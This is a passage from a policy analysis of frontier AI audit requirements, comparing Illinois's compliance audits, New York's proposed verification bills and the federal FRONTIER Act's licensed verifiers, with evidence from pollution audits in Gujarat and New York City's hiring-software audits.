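The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The developer keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

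Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, so it is strange that the audit clause doesn't give that office the right to read the full report. The EU's AI Office, by comparison, receives Model Reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. Illinois allows the same broader redactions as California, and officials who read a developer's justification for a redaction can't see the text that was removed. The Attorney General might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but the grounds for suing could be in the redacted text.

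An unfavourable audit report doesn't by itself lead to a fine or stop a company from selling its model. But the Act penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the Attorney General could base a case on the auditor's findings. The developer has no separate duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

### One model under two frameworks

The audit's main weakness is that the developer writes most of the standard the auditor applies. For example, two companies with equally capable models must both cover biological weapons in their frameworks, but they could be audited against different standards.

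Company A writes that it will apply appropriate mitigations before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it may seek outside advice. Company B writes that two outside laboratories will each put 400 requests to every new model with its safeguards switched on, and that it will not release the model if either laboratory gets more than four dangerous answers.

The wording of A's framework is realistic. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites an existing commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", as a promise that no one can meaningfully audit.

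Suppose that each company hires one laboratory, which gets 12 dangerous answers from 400 requests. Each company then adds a filter and releases its model without repeating the test.

| What the auditor examines | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The framework promised none, so one laboratory is more than enough. | The framework promised two laboratories and the company used one. This is a deviation. |
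| The 12 dangerous answers | The framework has no limit, so the number breaks nothing. | The limit was four, so the model failed. |
| The decision to release | A memo records that managers considered the filter appropriate. No deviation. | The company released a model that had failed its test. This is a serious deviation. |
| Likely conclusion | The company substantially complied. | The company did not substantially comply. |

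Both models pose the same risk to the public, but only Company B has broken its framework and could be penalized. A lawyer would therefore have good reason to recommend Company A's wording to either company.

An auditor who wanted to challenge A's mitigations could do so more easily through the assessment of internal controls, by reporting that A had no procedure for deciding what "appropriate" meant. The auditor could also try to find that the mitigations weren't appropriate, since the word does set some kind of standard. But A could reply that its framework leaves that judgement to its managers, who made it and wrote it down, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

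Readers would also learn more from a clean report on B than from one on A. If B had kept its promises, they would know that two laboratories had tested the model and that neither got more than four dangerous answers in 400. Readers of a clean report on A would learn only that someone at the company had considered the question.

B's commitment could be precise but still weak. If B had set its limit at 200 dangerous answers, the result of 12 would have passed, and the auditor would have had no grounds to object. B could also rewrite the framework after seeing the result, raising the limit to 15 and requiring one laboratory instead of two. Since B has 30 days to publish a change, it could apparently release the model first. The auditor would check that B had published a justification, but the Act doesn't require the justification to be good.

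A small difference in drafting lets developers be vaguer in Illinois than in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles much the same topics, but the Illinois text omits those words. New York's Attorney General could argue that a framework like A's isn't detailed enough to comply, while an auditor in Illinois would have less basis for that finding.

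### What publication and the ban on false statements add

Defenders of the law can reply that the audit is meant to work alongside public disclosure. Both frameworks are public, so a journalist, a customer or a competitor can compare them and see that A has promised almost nothing. New York's legislature relied on similar reasoning when it found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary. If large customers or insurers came to prefer companies with testable promises, vague promises would put a company at a disadvantage.

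This could work, but only if outsiders care enough to compare the frameworks. Disclosure under these laws is also less standardised than New York's finding suggests. Illinois specifies the topics a framework must cover but not the units of measurement. If company B limits dangerous answers and a third company promises a number of hours of expert testing, a reader can't tell which is stricter.

The ban on false statements is stronger. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Breaking the ban is itself a violation and carries a civil penalty. The ban also covers claims about matters outside the framework. If A's chief executive falsely told reporters that independent experts approve every model before release, the company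 could face a penalty even though its framework includes no such requirement. Because the ban is in the audited section, the auditor should also look for such statements.

The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Like the audit, it is most effective against exact claims, because they are easier to disprove. Anyone with access to the records can show that "two laboratories tested this model" is false, but disproving "we apply appropriate mitigations" would take an argument about what is appropriate. The ban therefore makes it harder for A to exaggerate what it does, but gives it no reason to promise more.

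### Auditing with few accepted standards

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, those standards are an established set of rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the result. Financial auditors also have separate accounting rules that define what correct accounts look like. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of either. The trade groups' main objection was that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, auditing methods or settled safety standards.

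The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the requirement itself should encourage people to enter the field. The centre adds that the audit is modest, since it covers compliance and avoids the contested question of how safe a model should be. I think this second point answers the objection better, at least for frameworks like B's. Counting laboratories and reading test logs is ordinary audit work, which an auditor could do with methods from other fields. The objection is stronger when a framework is vague, because a term like "appropriate" gives even a skilled auditor nothing to count.

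Finding auditors may be harder than the centre implies. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of auditors to be small at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The firm suggests looking at related fields such as cybersecurity auditing. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, there is roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise.

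California may supply some of the missing structure. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside checks in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations, which the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A 2025 version of the bill, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, required auditors to follow generally accepted industry practices, so it relied on the same unwritten standards as the Illinois law.

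Nobody in Illinois has a clear duty to write standards for the audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Without that guidance, the first few auditors will probably set the standard themselves, in contracts they negotiate with the companies they audit.

The phrase "substantially complied" leaves even more room for interpretation. If a developer kept 48 of the 50 promises in its framework, one auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might refuse because the two broken promises were the biological tests. The Act doesn't specify whether to count promises or weigh them by the harm that breaking them could cause. Weighing them requires some of the judgement about risk that a compliance audit is supposed to avoid.

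The report also only has to describe "material" deviations. Levi and colleagues omit this limit when they write that the report must explain each deviation. An auditor who considered a missed test immaterial could leave it out. The penalty clause is stricter, since it applies to a developer that "fails to comply" with its framework and doesn't mention substantial compliance. A developer could therefore pass its audit and still be liable for a missed test that the Attorney General might never hear about.

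### How the audit reached Illinois

The idea of requiring annual audits came from California, where it first appeared alongside much heavier duties. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and put reasonable safeguards in place. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a yearly outside audit starting in 2026 and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

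The auditor would have checked compliance with those provisions. Formally, this was a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but to decide whether a developer had obeyed a ban on unreasonable risk, the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. Company A's vague framework would have protected it much less, because the bill contained a standard that A hadn't written.

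Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". California's next attempt, SB 53, concentrated on transparency. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed adding annual audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give what it called a nascent industry of auditors time to grow. The version Newsom signed that September requires no audits. Illinois has adopted much the same audit requirement as the committee proposed, but its audits start two years earlier.

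New York similarly dropped the outside audits included in early versions of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the removal to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. The final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on published frameworks, incident reports and a ban on false statements. Its findings repeat California's acknowledgement that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

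### New York's verification bills

Some New York legislators have tried to restore the audit. On May 15, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill that would add annual outside verification to the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). A bill with the same text followed in the Assembly on July 29, three weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315 (New York State Assembly, 2026). The bills would avoid several of the problems in the Illinois clause.

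| | Illinois law | New York bills |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the report | Material deviations | Any instance of non-compliance with the framework |
| Vague promises | No express duty to comment | The verifier says where the framework may need more clarity and detail |
| Redactions | Checked only as part of the audited section | The verifier says whether they comply with the law |
| What the state can read | A redacted copy | The full report, on request |
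| Who publishes the summary | The developer | The verifier |
| Who may do the work | Any firm that meets the Act's tests | From 2029, only firms that the state has accredited |

New York's financial regulator, whose office administers the RAISE Act, would write the accreditation rules by July 2028 and review them every year. It could withdraw a firm's accreditation and bar the firm's employees from taking jobs with a frontier developer for a time after they leave. It would also decide how much access verifiers need. But in Illinois, each developer and its auditor will have to work out most of these matters themselves.

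The comment on clarity would make the biggest difference to Company A. Its verifier would have to report that nobody could test a promise of "appropriate mitigations", and the Attorney General could read that finding in full. But A wouldn't have to rewrite the promise, and the verifier still wouldn't say whether 12 dangerous answers in 400 was too many. The New York bills would improve the compliance audit, but it still wouldn't assess adequacy.

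Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state Act if the emergency management agency has designated it as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept a federal substitute only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. The statute requires those audits to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

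## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private verifiers

An Illinois-style compliance audit doesn't test whether a developer's promises are strong enough. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would keep that audit and add an adequacy assessment for the biggest developers, carried out by federally licensed private firms. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. They developed it as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The discussion draft of that package, which they released in June, already included the private verifiers and the benchmark they would apply, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

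### Three tiers of duties

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives divides frontier developers into three tiers and adds duties at each successive tier. Its monetary thresholds cover a 36-month period and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
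| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

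A developer has to pass both money thresholds to enter a tier. A company that had spent $30 billion of investors' money on AI but earned only $4 billion would need an auditor but no IVO, however capable its model. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Only Congress could lower the 10^26 figure if better training methods let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing.

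The annual audit for large developers follows much of the Illinois wording, including the "substantially complied" test and the developer's power to restrict note-taking. Auditors would have more access than in Illinois, since they could question staff and examine systems as well as documents. A developer that redacts a publication would also have to send the Under Secretary the full text, although a separate clause on audit reports mentions only a redacted copy. The federal ban on false statements is narrower than the one in Illinois because it covers only transparency reports, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading.

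The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Illinois has no equivalent. These requirements could oblige every framework to state a numerical limit for each dangerous capability, and a company that promised only "appropriate mitigations" would then be in breach before any audit. But the bill only says that the requirements must address a list of topics much like the one in the state laws.

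### How a verifier would work

An IVO would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, for models in internal use as well as those on sale. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Any security restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see. Each assessment would go through four steps:

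1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer forwards the opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the report.

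If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to see whether someone else could reproduce a finding.

The bill is much less clear about what happens if the IVO finds the safeguards inadequate. The penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to procedural failures, such as failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or missing a report. No clause requires a developer to meet the benchmark or carry out the IVO's recommendations.

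Suppose an IVO recommends retraining a model to remove its knowledge of a dangerous pathogen, and the company replies that it will add a warning message instead. If the IVO gives its opinion that a warning isn't enough and the company forwards that opinion on time, the company has done everything the section expressly requires. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might provide a way to make recommendations binding. But that phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers, so it may refer only to corrections by the IVO.

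Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for holding AI companies and their verifiers accountable to one public standard. The bill holds verifiers accountable more directly, since they can lose their licences if models they approved fall short. A developer that falls short faces bad publicity and, in extreme cases, an emergency order.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

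To meet the IVO's benchmark, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, the definition calls for a comparison of two sums:

Σ (probability of each benefit × its value) > Σ (probability of each catastrophe × its harm)

The probabilities on the right are those that remain after the developer has applied its safeguards. The bill contains no figures for either side.

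A model might have expected benefits of $20 billion a year and one possible catastrophe, a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the annual probability of the attack is below 2%. If the attack would kill 10 million people, the limit falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Doubling the benefits doubles the risk that the benchmark allows.

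Estimating the probability would be harder. The IVO might estimate how many people each year would try to use the model for such an attack, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how many of those would succeed only because of the model's help. With 50 attempts, a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.1% chance of success after that, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.005 a year, a probability of about 0.5%, so the model passes the 2% limit. But if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 13%, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same laboratory results.

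The benefits are no easier to estimate. The definition doesn't specify whether to count gains outside the United States, how far ahead to look, or whether to compare the model with no AI or with the models already on sale. If a rival's model can do nearly the same work, the new one may add little benefit but also little risk.

The definition also includes every anticipated benefit, however small, but includes a harm only if a single incident could pass the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A thousand separate frauds of $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, none of which would count.

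The benchmark also compares total benefits with total expected harm, so it could excuse a developer from taking a cheap precaution. Suppose a model offers $20 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $50 million filter would halve that harm. The model passes without the filter. A duty to take reasonable care would normally require the filter, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm and costs a hundredth of that. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the IVO recommends the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, which this model has already achieved.

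Most verifiers would probably avoid this arithmetic and give a professional opinion on the safeguards instead. That would be more practical, but readers would find it harder to see how much risk the verifier had accepted and in return for what.

The benchmark is therefore still a principle. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, while the FRONTIER Act would bring in a private body to judge this. That judgment would be more independent, but Congress would still not have decided how much risk the public should bear. The Under Secretary could bring the benchmark much closer to a prescriptive rule by setting minimum requirements for assessments that fix the attack scenarios, the value of a life and the way to count benefits.

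### Emergency orders

An IVO would have no power to stop a model. If it determined that a model fell short of the benchmark in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, the definition could cover a model that poses such a risk today, even if there is no sign of an attack. On that reading, verifiers would have to refer almost any model with a serious unresolved weakness. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

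The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. If the Secretary served the order on March 1, the developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The decision would be due within 30 days of the request, by April 10 at the latest. The order would lapse by April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal of a final order would require a new finding.

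No court could review the order before it became final, except on constitutional claims, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. Supporters of fast action can answer that waiting for a judge could do more harm if the danger is real. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

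An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would have much less effect on a model whose weights strangers had already downloaded. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

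### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. In their model, the government chooses an outcome and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail. Clark and Hadfield illustrated the idea with commercial drones, whose AI systems attackers could try to fool.

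California took up a version of licensed private verification in SB 813. An early draft would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. The final scheme is voluntary, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a verifier.

The case for private verifiers rests mainly on expertise and speed. Government salaries are low by AI industry standards, and a private firm could pay specialists more. It could also change its tests without waiting for an agency to rewrite a regulation. A firm applying for a licence would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, and a plan for keeping them up to date. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because, he argues, it addresses the threat from frontier models without writing detailed technical standards into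 law.

Competition could also make verifiers more lenient. The very large tier probably contains fewer than a dozen companies, so losing one client could threaten a verifier's survival. Developers choose their own verifiers, and the bill doesn't require them to switch periodically. A developer could compare the licensed firms' methods and hire the one whose tests its models were most likely to pass. Even if verifiers didn't deliberately favour their clients, they might come to share their clients' view of what is normal, a problem economists call regulatory capture.

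The bill offers several safeguards against this:

- The Under Secretary must find an applicant independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must write rules on conflicts of interest and sources of funding.
- The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier doesn't follow its plan, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods.
- A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified fail the benchmark, unless it had identified the failure and the developer ignored adequate recommendations.
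- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on the verifiers' independence and the state of the market.

Some of these leave important details to the rules. For compliance auditors, for example, the bill bans fees that depend on the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs. It also forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for it.

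The threat of losing a licence would work best if officials could tell good verifiers from bad ones by their results. They might manage this with drones, because minor accidents are common enough to compare, but catastrophes are rare. If one verifier's clients together ran a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and another's ran a 0.1% risk, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in five years would be about 95% for the first and 99.5% for the second, so both would most likely have clean records. Officials would have to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes the expertise that licensing was supposed to let the government do without. Repeating some assessments would help, and the Under Secretary would have the power to order it.

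The threat of lawsuits would give verifiers little further reason to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules couldn't be found guilty of it. Without some protection, few firms might become verifiers, because one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But Congress could instead have capped their liability or required insurance, and either would have left them with more to lose from a careless assessment.

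### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue three sets of regulations. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Another would govern the licensing and oversight of verifiers. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are significant enough to trigger new duties. The office would have to publish a proposal for each set and consider public comments before issuing the final version.

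Missing the deadline would matter most for licensing. Developers' duties to write frameworks and hire auditors would begin a year after enactment, whether or not the rules were ready. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one that could take on a client, and would never begin if no licence were issued. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the first licence took another six months, developers would not have to hire an IVO until about the end of June 2029.

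The office might have trouble doing all this. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office only through a definition. The June draft gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and gave CAISI special powers to pay technical experts more. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, and it lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could still fund the office separately.

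Money wouldn't solve the shortage of methods. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the benchmark. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warned that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methodologies that don't yet exist. The Under Secretary might therefore be unable to license anyone at first without approving plans that fail the test, and might do so anyway under pressure to get the scheme started.

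The June draft also protected whistleblowers across the AI industry. The July bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially but omits those protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, objects that an employee could use the reporting channel and then lose their job. Verifiers would lose a useful source of information if employees were afraid to talk to anyone outside the company.

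### What would happen to state law

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could displace three frontier laws and several others that put obligations on developers.

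The July bill has no time limit. It forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws to protect children, among others. They might also argue that an obligation already in force isn't "new", though the sponsors evidently meant to include such obligations.

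The clause could leave gaps. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state therefore couldn't require a smaller developer to disclose a catastrophic risk, even though federal law wouldn't require it either. The ban on state obligations also has no delayed start, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, up to a year before large developers needed a federal framework. California would have to stop enforcing its own framework duty during that time.

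Trahan announced a change to the bill on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a new summary of the bill replaces this clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. This should remove most of the gaps, but courts or officials would have to decide what counts as more protective. Illinois's law, for example, has a broader ban on false statements than the July bill but gives auditors a weaker right of access, so the answer could depend on whether courts or officials compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

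### The rival proposals

In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Three months later the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

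The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, supports preemption and estimates that it would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and that most of the savings are extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which the association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is weak evidence about the cost of a few laws on frontier developers.

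OpenAI, which would almost certainly belong to the very large tier, has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was less supportive in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states be free to go further. The July bill meets the demand for audits but only partly meets the demand for government standards. Officials would set minimum requirements and approve verifiers' methods, but developers would still choose their own risk thresholds.

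Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order first and defend it in court later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

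In September, senators were debating a different approach, a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Such a duty is as broad as the House benchmark, but it could cover a developer's failure to add a cheap filter, which a comparison of total benefits and risks would excuse. According to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. By the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then released her own framework, which included a role for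 federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

On the same day as Trahan's revisions, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and an outside check on developers' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would also let states adopt stronger protections, so the two House proposals now largely agree on preemption.

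None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The U.S. House of Representatives referred H.R. 9925 to two committees, where it remained in early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were seeking comments on their outline before finishing the text. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

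## What mandated audits have produced in other fields

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028 and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so evidence on how mandatory audits work has to come from other fields. Economists ran a randomised experiment on one scheme, which audited factory pollution in India. New York City's audits of hiring software and the EU's audits of large online platforms are closer in subject to AI regulation, but the evidence on them is observational and therefore weaker.

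### Factory pollution in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480, while a proper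 audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the 2009 and 2010 audit years.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Experiment (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
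| Who pays | The plant, at whatever price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who re-checks the readings | As a rule, nobody | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20%, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the re-checks |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, whose auditors had not been told that re-checks were possible. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. The audit readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29%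 of readings as compliant.

The new terms cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. They had the same skills and equipment at both groups of plants, so incompetence can't explain the difference. A competence test, such as the one in Illinois, wouldn't have caught the problem.

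Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audit visits it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the experiment than in the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, it was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations.

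Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom used its harshest measures, closure warnings and disconnection, against smaller violations. It took them in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. In Illinois, an unfavourable audit carries no penalty of its own, so an honest report may change a developer's behaviour only if the Attorney General is likely to act on it.

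The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues expect the effects of the changes to depend on each other. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Re-checks would also do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

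A legislature that copies only one part therefore can't count on the same result. Illinois bans fees that depend on the findings but lets the developer pick, pay and replace its auditor. It doesn't require developers to rotate auditors, which is a popular remedy. Gujarat's usual system already required rotation, and auditors still filed false reports.

Assigning auditors would be harder in frontier AI, where there are only a few large developers and auditors need time to understand each one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes a lot of work to learn. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop AI companies shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the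 companies they review.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If the tool selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

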